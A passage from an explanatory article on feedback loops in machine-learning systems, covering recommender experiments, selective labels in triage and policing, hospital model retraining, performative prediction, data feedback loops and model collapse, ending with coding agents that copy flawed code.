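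An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this trade-off. The algorithm that relied on residents' own visits was the most accurate at predicting past behaviour in all four areas, but it left people 15% to 21% more segregated than they really were. Weng and colleagues also tried adding a bonus for less-visited venues. In Boston, this reduced the number of lost venues by 54% to 75% and lowered accuracy on the standard test by less than 15%.

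The simulation also shows why some loops take a long time to notice. In Boston, the share of lost venues levelled off within weeks when the recommender was never retrained. With weekly retraining, it kept growing throughout the three years, so a one-month trial would have missed much of the damage.

### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms produced a lasting effect much faster. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it gave these clips a small ranking bonus between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly selected 10% of users. The bonus ended once a clip had appeared in a user's feed, so the campaign directly changed at most one video for each person, while a typical user received about 400 videos a day.

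Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher and its overall use was 2.18% higher. These averages include everyone eligible for the bonus, although only about 18% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2% of the control group.

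The effects outlasted the campaign. Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the following week and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Overall use remained between 0.8% and 1.0% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer statistically detectable. The reminder may have slightly reduced late-night use among users who had not been active late at night in the previous week, though this result was only marginally significant.

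#### The inaction zone

Because the platform assigned users at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use. Luo and colleagues explain the increase with a model in which the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content. In the model, the recommender rarely showed these users such content, so it got little data that could correct the estimate.

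In the model, changing the recommendations takes effort, such as retraining or engineering work. The platform therefore changes them only when its estimate of a user's taste moves far enough from the current policy. The inaction zone is the range of movements too small to cause a change.

Suppose celebrity videos make up 10% of a user's feed, but 30% would suit the user best. The platform's estimate of the best share starts at 10%, and the platform changes the feed only if that estimate moves by more than five percentage points. New evidence moves the estimate by *w* × (30 − 10) points, where *w* is the weight of the evidence, between zero and one. Routine viewing includes few celebrity videos, so its evidence is weak. With a weight of 0.1, the estimate rises to 12% and the feed stays the same. If the campaign produces clearer evidence, with a weight of 0.5, the estimate rises to 20%. The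 platform then updates the feed, and the new recommendations remain after the campaign ends.

These numbers are invented. Luo and colleagues use the zone to explain how a brief disturbance could have a lasting effect when months of ordinary use had changed nothing. They don't claim to have measured the zone on the real platform.

#### Learning, persuasion or habit

The best evidence for algorithmic learning is that the treatment group's feeds changed, and the change lasted. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the control group, anime a 2.5% larger share, and books a 2.4% smaller share. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment. Novelty or a persuasive message would more likely have produced a brief increase in use, centred on the reminder clips.

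Luo and colleagues also considered whether the clips had acted as advertisements for celebrity culture. If so, users should have become especially willing to watch related videos when the system offered them. But users played a higher proportion of recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. This counts against advertising for particular kinds of video, though the researchers acknowledge they can't fully exclude the possibility that the campaign made people like the app more in general. They point out, however, that users spent no more or less time on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select.

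Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The model predicts the largest effect among users who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. If the system had mainly discovered an interest in celebrities, it's also odd that the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of games.

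Habit might explain some of this. People who stayed up late during the campaign may have kept doing so, and the recommender takes the time of day into account. If games and anime are more popular at night, a user who watches more at night would see more of them even if the system's estimate of their tastes had not changed. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns instead of reshaping the feed, but this argument doesn't cover a change in viewing hours.

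The researchers inferred the recommender's updates from users' feeds rather than observing them directly. A more decisive experiment would have shown the clips to a third group and kept that group's responses out of the training data. The evidence favours algorithmic learning over short-lived persuasion or novelty, but it can't show how much of the lasting increase came from the algorithm and how much from users' own habits. The total effect may be larger than the estimates, because both groups shared parts of the recommender, so the campaign's data could have changed the control group's feeds too.

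Luo and colleagues think the campaign corrected the system's wrong estimate of users' preferences. In their account, the ordinary loop had preserved the error by withholding the content that would have revealed it. The campaign made the system try something it ranked low, much as a bandit algorithm does by design, and the recommendations then matched users' preferences better. However, they measured that improvement by how much people watched, while the campaign was meant to get people to stop watching and sleep. The experiment did not measure whether users were better off.

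## Triage systems that decide which mistakes get recorded, from 2018

Triage means sorting cases by urgency when there are too few people to examine them all closely. Triage systems leave the same kind of gap in their records as a recommender that gets no rating for a film it never shows, but the missing cases can include emergencies. If a help desk's urgency model wrongly rates a ticket as routine, no senior technician reads it, and the log may never show the mistake.

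This is a problem of selective labels, which exist only for cases an earlier decision let through. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. If a model would have released someone the judge jailed, nobody can check whether the model was right.

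D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem at a company that made small loans. When an officer approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment records showed which decision was right. The company had no such records for loans that the model would have approved but the officer refused, because those loans were never made.

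Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, and its officers refuse 100 whom a model would have accepted. On this group, the model would make 100 more mistakes than the officers if all 100 would have defaulted, and 100 fewer if all would have repaid. The difference is therefore uncertain by 200 mistakes per 1,000 applicants, and studying more approved loans doesn't narrow that range. D’Amour explains a 2025 method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that uses a randomised trial to narrow it. Under certain assumptions, such a trial can measure exactly whether AI advice improves the officers' decisions, but can only set limits on how well the AI would do alone.

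Selective labels create a direct loop when they train the model that makes the next decisions.

### Patrols that create their own records

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. Some records come from residents' reports, and others from incidents that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover incidents only in the places they visit, so the software influences its own future data. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyzed the consequences of this feedback in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017, formally published in 2018).

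The model represents a police force with one officer and two areas as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded incident, and its colour shows the area. Every day, the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour.

Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to the first area and an 11% chance in the second. The second area has 52.4% of the crime, so it should get 52.4% of the patrols. But its share of new records is always larger than its current share of patrols:

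| Patrols sent to the second area | New records that come from the second area |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

The new records pull the next patrols further towards the second area. Ensign and colleagues proved that, in the urn model, every patrol eventually goes there. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the force's initial records, so the software never identifies the rates as equal.

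The proof establishes the direction of the loop but gives little information about its speed, which can be very slow. With rates of 10% and 11%, the urn's average behaviour implies that records in the second area would have to grow about 31 billion-fold from an even start before that area received 90% of the patrols. The loop runs faster when the areas differ more or when the software stops counting old records.

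The researchers also ran the urn model for 1,000 simulated days using figures from Oakland, California, and gave each record a 1% chance of expiring per round. One run compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had only seven. Estimates based on health surveys suggested that drug use was about two-thirds as common in the second area as in the first. The first should therefore have received 61% of patrols, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there.

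Residents' reports act as an outside check, provided that patrols don't affect who reports crime. If reports carry half the weight in the 10% and 11% example, 53.6% of patrols go to the second area under Ensign and colleagues' formula, close to the correct 52.4%. The error is larger when crime rates differ more, which is also when a force has most to gain from directing its patrols. In simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the feedback loop persisted even with many reports.

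The researchers propose discarding more of the discovered incidents from heavily patrolled areas. If officers visit an area 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of what they discover there. With this filter, PredPol's simulated predictions varied around the correct rates instead of moving further and further from them. But the remedy assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, at rates that match the true crime rate in every area. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting is uneven. Their experiments also used simulated patrols, so the results don't measure how strong the loop is in a real police force.

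### Hospital records after a prediction has changed treatment

Hospitals usually record an outcome for every patient, but a prediction may have changed that outcome, and they have no record of what would have happened without the prediction.

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated wrong predictions of death coming true, as in Fybish and Susnjak's example of the patient moved to supportive care. They used the records of 31,269 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital. Whenever a model wrongly predicted that a survivor would die, they changed the patient's record to a death. They then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

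The researchers tracked the false-positive rate, the share of survivors for whom the model predicts death. It started at 20% and kept rising on a separate set of unaltered records. The hospital could easily have missed the rise, because after each update the researchers reset the model's cut-off so that the rate was 20% on the data available for training, which included the altered records. An engineer looking only at those data would have seen 20% every time. AUC, a common accuracy measure that scores how well a model ranks patients by risk, also stayed level in one of the tests.

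With the loop, a model that the researchers never updated did better than one they updated every year, contrary to the usual advice to keep models up to date. The yearly updates did help when there was no loop. Updating on only the most recent records, which can help a model adapt to ordinary drift, was among the worst choices because it gave the altered labels more influence.

The increase was slower when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. The best practical remedy was to exclude from later training every patient the model had predicted would die. This worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, which a real hospital could not identify. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and in its main version doctors accepted every wrong prediction of death.

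Successful treatment can also distort the data. For example, when nurses' follow-up keeps frail patients from being readmitted, the readmission records make those patients look low-risk. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the same effect for a model whose correct warnings lead doctors to prevent some deaths.

The study used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one simulation, only 5% of the correct warnings prevented a death. At a cut-off that caught 90% of deaths, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell from 44% to 27% after one retraining. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly rated as safe had bad outcomes because doctors neglected them, so successful treatment may not explain the whole decline.

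Using one model can also make patient records less useful for training another. Acute kidney injury can be fatal, so a model that helps doctors prevent it also changes which patients die. Vaid and colleagues simulated the use of a kidney injury model and then trained a new model to predict death. The new model's specificity was 63% if no one had used the kidney model, 58% if the kidney model had prevented 5% of the injuries it correctly predicted, and 54% if it had prevented half of them. The team building the new model might not know about the kidney model.

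According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published version of the study found that retraining a mortality model once reduced its specificity by 9% to 39%, while earlier use of a kidney model reduced a new mortality model's specificity by 8% to 15%. These are relative losses, so the fall from 44% to 27% counts as 39%.

The records made false alarms look like correct predictions in Adam and colleagues' simulation, and made correct warnings look like false alarms in Vaid and colleagues' simulation. In both, retraining without knowing how the prediction had affected treatment caused harm. Vaid and colleagues tried excluding patients whose care had changed, or marking them in the data, but neither fully restored performance. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid nevertheless recommends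 that health systems track these patients, because even a partial correction requires a list of them.

### Support tickets that nobody escalates

Companies automated ticket triage before they had large language models. *Cognitive system to achieve human-level accuracy in automated assignment* (Mandal, Malhotra and colleagues, 2018) describes IBM software that read emails to help desks and sent each one to a team. Three service providers used it for more than 40,000 emails a month. It was right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 85% for human dispatchers, according to the ticketing systems' audit logs.

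Sending a ticket to the wrong team often leaves a record of the mistake, because that team passes it on, but failing to escalate an urgent ticket to a specialist or manager may leave none. This gap in the records can then affect other systems. In *Triage in Software Engineering*, a survey of 234 papers, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that triage results feed software that looks for the causes of faults and predicts new ones. Companies can also turn ticket records into instructions for staff, as Tencent does with its ticket-to-procedure system.

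*TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an escalation system at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing business. Whenever a customer adds to a support ticket, a language model assigns the ticket a category, such as system failure or customer complaint. "Others" means that the ticket doesn't need escalating. For any other category, the system alerts the relevant specialist unless it has already escalated a similar problem.

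The specialist can vote the alert up or down, or open the customer's chat through a link. An upvote turns the model's own output into a training label. If the specialist joins the chat through the link without voting, TickIt treats this as indirect approval, although some specialists may join only to check whether the alert was justified. After a downvote, the model writes new reasoning to fit the corrected category, which also becomes a training example.

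From August to December 2024, TickIt processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. Specialists voted on 472 escalations, and about 81% of the votes were favourable. The researchers retrained the model on 312 of these tickets and 148 that staff had labelled by hand before the launch. They tested it on the other 160 tickets with votes, all from November and December.

Measured by recall and precision, the loop improved the system. Retraining raised recall, the share of tickets needing escalation that the system finds, from 0.821 to 0.912. Precision, the share of its escalations that were justified, stayed at about 0.82.

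#### What the test left out

TickIt had escalated all 160 test tickets. During the test period, the old and new versions ran side by side, and a ticket went to a specialist if either version flagged it, so the old version could reveal some of the new version's mistakes. But if both versions missed an urgent ticket, it never got a vote and could not enter the test. The two versions used the same language model, so they probably missed many of the same tickets.

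The test also contained few tickets that did not need escalation. If 81% of the test tickets deserved escalation, the same share as among all votes, then a rule that escalated everything would have had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 1. Its F1 score, which combines the two, would have been about 0.895, higher than TickIt's 0.862. Such a rule would be useless on the full stream of tickets, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a system can pick out the urgent ones.

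TickIt's actual recall depends on how many of the 18,054 tickets it did not escalate were emergencies. The table assumes that 81% of the 2,012 escalations, or about 1,630, were justified, and shows the recall for three possible rates of missed emergencies.

| Emergencies among the unescalated tickets | Number missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 99% |
| 1% | 181 | 90% |
| 5% | 903 | 64% |

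The published figures are compatible with every row. Even the 81% is uncertain, because it comes from the 23% of escalations that received a vote, and those may not be typical. A random audit of the unescalated tickets would narrow the range.

Liu and colleagues report that TickIt can overlook a serious problem if the customer describes it blandly, and can escalate a ticket needlessly if the customer exaggerates. Votes can correct only the needless escalations, because an overlooked ticket never reaches a specialist through TickIt. It therefore produces no downvote and no training example, and the next version may well make the same mistake.

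Staff sometimes escalated tickets by hand, which could have provided evidence of what TickIt had missed, but the researchers left these tickets out of the test. They did find that problems took 39% less time to fix, on average, when TickIt escalated the ticket than when staff did. This comparison may be unfair to the staff, because if they escalated the tickets TickIt had failed to recognise, they were dealing with more obscure problems.

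### Asking staff what the system missed

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which Airbnb collected more detailed feedback. The "agents" are human support staff. Forty of them used an AI assistant that found relevant documents and drafted two replies to each customer message. The staff chose the better draft, recorded whether they used it and why, and rated the documents. They also listed any information they needed that the assistant had not found.

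This last step recorded the kind of mistake that TickIt's votes left out. A person was already handling every case in the pilot and could notice an omission. Reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the judgements about missing information that staff made during a conversation, compared with 63.9% of those staff made afterwards.

The pilot covered more than 5,000 cases. Airbnb retrained its models on the new feedback and compared them with its previous models and with models retrained on labels that staff had made the older way, outside live conversations.

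| Measure | Before retraining | Older labels | Pilot labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the relevant documents found in the top 75 results | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight results that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness of replies, from 0 to 1 | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies, from 0 to 1 | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

The pilot labels gave the best results on every measure, but the older labels produced about 50% to 70% of each gain. The new process also cut the time between model updates from three months to weeks. Staff adopted the assistant's suggestions 4.5% more often.

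A further experiment showed why it helps to collect several kinds of feedback. When Airbnb trained a model on the drafts that staff clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred drafts that staff had also adopted raised helpfulness less, to 0.718, but increased the citation score to 0.137.

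The test cases came from the pilot, which may have favoured models trained on the pilot's labels. The pilot was also short and covered only English-language support, so it doesn't show whether the gains would last through many rounds of retraining or whether staff would tire of giving feedback. The researchers left customer satisfaction and the time taken to resolve cases for future work.

They also suggest making feedback optional, with "skip" as the default. This would save time but could bring back the problem of selective labels. If staff skip feedback when they are busy with difficult cases, the training data will contain too many easy ones. The researchers propose giving more weight to the kinds of cases that staff rarely label, but have not yet tested this.

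### Suggestions that staff accept unchecked

Staff feedback is an outside check only if staff examine the case before responding. Many ticketing systems could suggest a category and record it as correct unless someone changes it. Neither the TickIt paper nor the Airbnb paper measures how often staff accept a suggested category without checking it, though this could make a large difference.

Suppose a model suggests categories for 1,000 tickets and gets 100 wrong. Staff correct every mistake they check, and they are equally likely to check right and wrong suggestions. If the company measures accuracy by how many suggestions staff leave unchanged, it gets these results:

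| Suggestions that staff check | Wrong labels that remain | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 90% |
| 60% | 40 | 94% |
| 20% | 80 | 98% |

The model looks most accurate when staff check least, and the mistakes they don't catch enter the next round of training as correct labels. If staff then check even less because the model looks accurate, the loop gets stronger.

Careful feedback also contains mistakes. In the Airbnb pilot, reviewers compared what staff had recorded about using a draft with the reply the staff sent, and agreed with the record only 77.5% of the time.

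## Mathematical conditions for a loop to grow or settle, from 2020

Whether an error levels off or keeps growing depends on the loop gain, the fraction of it that reappears in the next cycle. The simplest model adds one other quantity, the fresh error that a system makes in every cycle regardless of what it inherits:

next error = *b* + *g* × current error

Here *b* is the fresh error and *g* is the loop gain. Suppose a model that sorts help-desk tickets adds 5% fresh error each cycle (*b* = 5%), and 60% of the error in one cycle carries over into the next (*g* = 60%). The error rises from 5% to 8%, then 9.8%, then about 10.9%, and settles at 12.5%. For any gain between zero and one, the error settles at *b*/(1 − *g*).

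| Loop gain | Where a fresh error of 5% settles | Cycles to complete 90% of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.25% | 2 |
| 0.6 | 12.5% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 22 |

With a gain of exactly one, the error rises by five percentage points every cycle. With a gain above one, each rise is larger than the last, until the error reaches a limit that isn't in the formula, such as 100%.

This is a teaching model. In a real system, the gain changes from cycle to cycle, and nobody can observe it directly. But the formula separates the mistakes a system makes from those it repeats. Since 2020, researchers have proved similar conditions for more realistic loops.

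### Retraining on data the model has changed

The usual theory of machine learning assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their framework, every possible model has an induced distribution, the pattern of cases and outcomes that would appear if someone deployed it. They judge a model by its performative risk, its average error on that distribution.

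In repeated retraining, each new model is the best fit to the data its predecessor induced. A stable point is a model that is already the best fit to the data it induces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal point is a model with the lowest performative risk.

Suppose a shop forecasts weekly sales of a product and gives it more shelf space when the forecast is high, which increases sales. Average sales are 10 plus half the forecast. If the shop first forecasts 10, it sells about 15. It retrains and forecasts 15, sells about 17.5, and gradually approaches 20, where the forecast equals average sales. If average sales are instead 10 plus 1.1 times the forecast, the forecasts go from 10 to 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and keep growing. The forecast would equal average sales only at −100, and retraining moves it away from that value. A real shop would run out of shelf space or customers, and the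 factor of 1.1 would fall.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

The sensitivity, *ε*, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two constants describe the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. Training follows that slope, so a large *β* means a small shift in the data can move the next model a long way. *γ* is the minimum curvature of the loss. A larger *γ* reduces how far a shift in the data can move the best-fitting model.

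The loop gain is therefore at most *εβ*/*γ*. One round of retraining leaves two models at most *εβ*/*γ* times as far apart as they were before. The shop uses squared error, for which *β* and *γ* are both 2, so the condition becomes *ε* < 1. In the two versions of the example, *ε* is 0.5 and 1.1.

If any of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least a half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The researchers also simulated retraining with real credit records, but they had to assume how loan applicants would respond to the model. Companies have the same difficulty applying the condition, because they rarely know *ε*.

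Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than using the latest data alone. Suppose drivers avoid a road with a high traffic forecast, so that the number of cars is 100 minus 1.1 times the forecast. If each forecast uses only the latest count, it moves from 40 to 56, 38.4 and 57.8, in widening swings. If it uses the average of the last two counts, it settles near 47.6. The same averaging would not make the shop's forecast settle when the factor is 1.1, because old and new sales figures both raise the forecast.

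### Why a stable model can be a bad one

At its stable point, the shop forecasts 20 and sells about 20, so its accuracy reports look fine. They don't show that half of those sales happen only because of the forecast, or whether another product would have been a better use of the shelf.

A stable model may not be the most accurate one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk. This happens when the sensitivity is between half the limit for convergence and the limit itself.

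A coin whose behaviour depends on the forecast shows how this is possible. If the forecast for heads is 50%, the coin lands heads half the time. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the true chance by 0.8 points. A forecast of 75% produces heads 70% of the time, so retraining lowers the forecast to 70%, then 66%, and eventually 50%. At 50%, the forecast is correct, but the coin is as unpredictable as it can be, and the average squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 100% would be too high, since the coin would land heads 90% of the time, yet its average squared error would be only 0.10.

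Perdomo and colleagues also showed that stable and optimal points are at most 2*Lε*/*γ* apart, where *L* is how fast the loss can change as the data change. A stable model is therefore close to an optimal one when feedback is weak.

Even the optimal point minimizes only prediction error. The forecast of 100% scores best because it makes the coin easier to predict. By the same measure, a hospital model could score well by causing the deaths it predicts, as in Fybish and Susnjak's example of the patient moved to supportive care. A hospital or lender that wants better outcomes has to measure them separately from prediction error.

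### When a model writes some of the labels

In the shop, the forecast changes what customers buy. A model can also change only the labels in later training data, for example when people accept its suggested photo tags and a later model trains on them. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analysed this case in *Data Feedback Loops*. In each round, people label *m* new examples, the current model labels *k* more, and the next model trains on everything collected so far.

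Taori and Hashimoto proved that if training never adds more than *δ* to the bias already in the data, the total added bias never exceeds *δ*(*m* + *k*)/*m*, however many rounds follow. This is the formula *b*/(1 − *g*) again, with *δ* as the fresh error and the model's share of new labels, *k*/(*m* + *k*), as the gain. If training adds up to two percentage points of bias and the model writes three-quarters of the new labels, the limit is eight points. The limit rises to 40 points if the model writes 95% of them, and there is no limit without any new human labels.

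The most accurate model can have a large *δ*. In the paper's example, photos of female health workers don't show whether each person is a nurse or a doctor, and the dataset contains twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that labels everyone a nurse is right 67% of the time, the highest possible accuracy, but its labels increase the proportion of nurses in the next dataset. Labelling a random two-thirds of the photos "nurse" preserves the ratio but reduces accuracy to 56%.

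The experiments broadly agreed with this account. Feedback was stable in a simple image-sorting task, but it increased gender bias when models labelled people's roles in photos. In text generation, it increased toxicity and repetition. The increase was smaller when the model drew words at random according to their probabilities than when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation.

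#### Hidden loops as repeated learning

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, described the whole cycle of collecting data, training and predicting as one repeated transformation of the data. One of their examples is a house-price model that learns partly from purchases it recommended. They studied the residuals, which are the differences between the recorded answers and the model's predictions.

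Their main theorem gives conditions under which the residuals either shrink to a spike at zero or spread out without limit. The researchers also discuss a case between these extremes, in which the distribution stops changing. The theorem applies only when the residuals narrow or widen in a particular way, so it doesn't prove that every hidden loop ends at one of the extremes.

Residuals can spike at zero even when the model is inaccurate, because the recorded answers may be the model's own. If the house-price model values every home 10% too high and buyers always pay its estimate, its residuals are all zero.

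The experiments used simple linear models and two synthetic datasets of 2,000 items each. In the main set-up, the model trained on a window of recent items. As each new item entered the window, the oldest dropped out. The new item came with either its true answer or an answer drawn at random around the model's prediction. The researchers varied how often items got a model-based answer (usage) and how widely those answers scattered around the prediction (adherence). Despite the name, a higher adherence value means people follow the prediction less closely.

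| Usage | Adherence setting | What happened to the residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Shrank towards zero |
| 10% | 0.9 | Stayed almost the same |
| 100% | 3 | Kept spreading |

By a rough calculation, the loop gain for the residuals' variance (their average squared size) is usage multiplied by the adherence setting, if the predictions stay right on average. This gives gains of 0, 0.09 and 3. With a gain of 0.09, the variance should settle at about 99% of its original value, which fits the middle row.

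Veprikov and colleagues call their designs strong simplifications. Real users might follow a model more closely as they come to trust it, which would change the gain over time.

### Model collapse and the value of old data

Generative models, which produce text or images, can create whole training examples as well as labels. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. The models lose rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

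The paper identifies three sources of error. A finite sample can miss rare cases, as with the die that never rolled a 2. A model may be too simple for the data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. The training procedure can also introduce errors. Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation fits a bell curve using only a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the curve eventually narrows to a single point.

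They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each generation of the model generated a dataset as large as the original, and the next generation trained on it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When every generation also received a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. The comparison is imperfect, because the models that received original text made ten passes through their data and the others made five. The models generated their text with beam search, the method that had amplified bias more in Taori and Hashimoto's experiments.

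#### Replacing data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues' proof assumes that new data replace the old. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that data accumulate on the web, so later models can train on the original human text and all the synthetic text produced since. They compared replacing data with accumulating it in a linear model, where they could calculate the error exactly. The table shows errors as multiples of the error after the first round. Its middle column covers a third case, in which each round discards the old data but generates a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been.

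| Round | Replace the data | Replace with ever more synthetic data | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Replacing the data corresponds to a loop gain of one, because all the old error remains and each round adds the same amount. When all the data is kept, the tenth batch is a tenth of the training set, so its noise adds a hundredth as much squared error as the first batch. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Keeping the original data therefore limits the error in this model, but the squared error still ends up about 64% higher than after the first round. The middle column shows that a larger dataset doesn't solve the problem if it is entirely synthetic.

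Tests on neural networks mostly agreed. Language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters got worse when synthetic stories replaced the previous dataset, but did as well or better when the stories were added to it. The original stories were also synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models that generated molecular shapes showed a similar pattern. Models that generated faces still got slowly worse with accumulated data and lost details such as glasses.

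The two 2024 papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Shumailov and colleagues had also found that retaining some original data helped. Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for an error that keeps growing. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. Both results can hold, because an error can stop falling without starting to rise. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data.

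#### Later refinements

Keeping the original data in the training set does not always prevent model collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) studied maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing parameters that make the training data most probable. They proved that, under certain smoothness conditions, the error stays small over many rounds even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that each round has enough samples. They also constructed models that violate these conditions. In one case, the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of failing, even though the training set still includes the original data. Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately, so the failures show the limits of the theory more than they predict what will happen to language models.

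Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, proved that the model converges on the true distribution under the assumption that every round adds both real and synthetic examples and developers keep all of them. After *t* rounds, its error is at most roughly proportional to *t* raised to the power −*p* or −*α*, whichever shrinks more slowly. Here *p* describes how fast the model would learn from real data alone, and *α* is the real share of each round's new data.

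If *p* is 0.5 and 60% of the new data are real, halving this limit takes four times as many rounds, the same as with no synthetic data. If only 10% are real, it takes 1,024 times as many. The model still converges in theory, but it might do so too slowly for a company ever to see the benefit.

Wang and colleagues' guarantee depends on keeping the old data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested generative models trained each round on a mix of fresh real data and the current model's output. With only 10% real data, the output moved further and further from the original distribution.

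The real data must also be representative. Wang and colleagues proved that if the data have a constant bias, the model converges on the biased distribution. If a ticket system records mistakes only on the cases it escalates, more records of the same kind would therefore make the model reproduce that bias more closely. Correcting the bias in later data can bring the model back towards the true distribution.

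By October 2026, the list of conditions for avoiding collapse had grown fairly long. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) names the quality of the first model, the share of real data, the growth of the training set, whether new data replace the old data or are added to them, and the regularity of the model. A claim that AI text will or won't ruin future models means little without these details.

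### Loops with a frozen model

The same mathematics applies when no one retrains the model. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) describes a closed loop as a system that produces an output, receives feedback that may include outside information, and updates its current state. That state can be a draft or an answer, so the description also covers collapse through retrieval, as in Druck and Smith's simulations.

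Suppose a frozen model rewrites a help-desk guide every month, using the previous version as its source. It repeats 90% of the old errors and adds five new ones, so the guide eventually contains about 50. If a technician then starts fixing half the errors in each new version, the number left after each check eventually falls to about 4.5, a reduction of about 91%. The reduction is more than half because the technician removes half of the new errors and also halves the loop gain, from 0.9 to 0.45.

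## Code bases that coding agents both write and read, from 2021

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it search files, edit them and run programs. Suppose a developer asks one to add a search page to the help desk's ticket software. The agent searches the repository (the program's files and their history) for similar code and finds a page that looks up employees by pasting whatever the user types into a database command. The agent copies this approach, and the new page works but has the same flaw as the old one. Someone who types part of a database command into either page could read or delete records, an attack called SQL injection. The next agent that has to write a database query will find two bad examples instead of one.

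As with the help article, the error returns to the model through what it reads. Agents also read instruction files, some written by models, but ordinary code alone can pass a flaw on.

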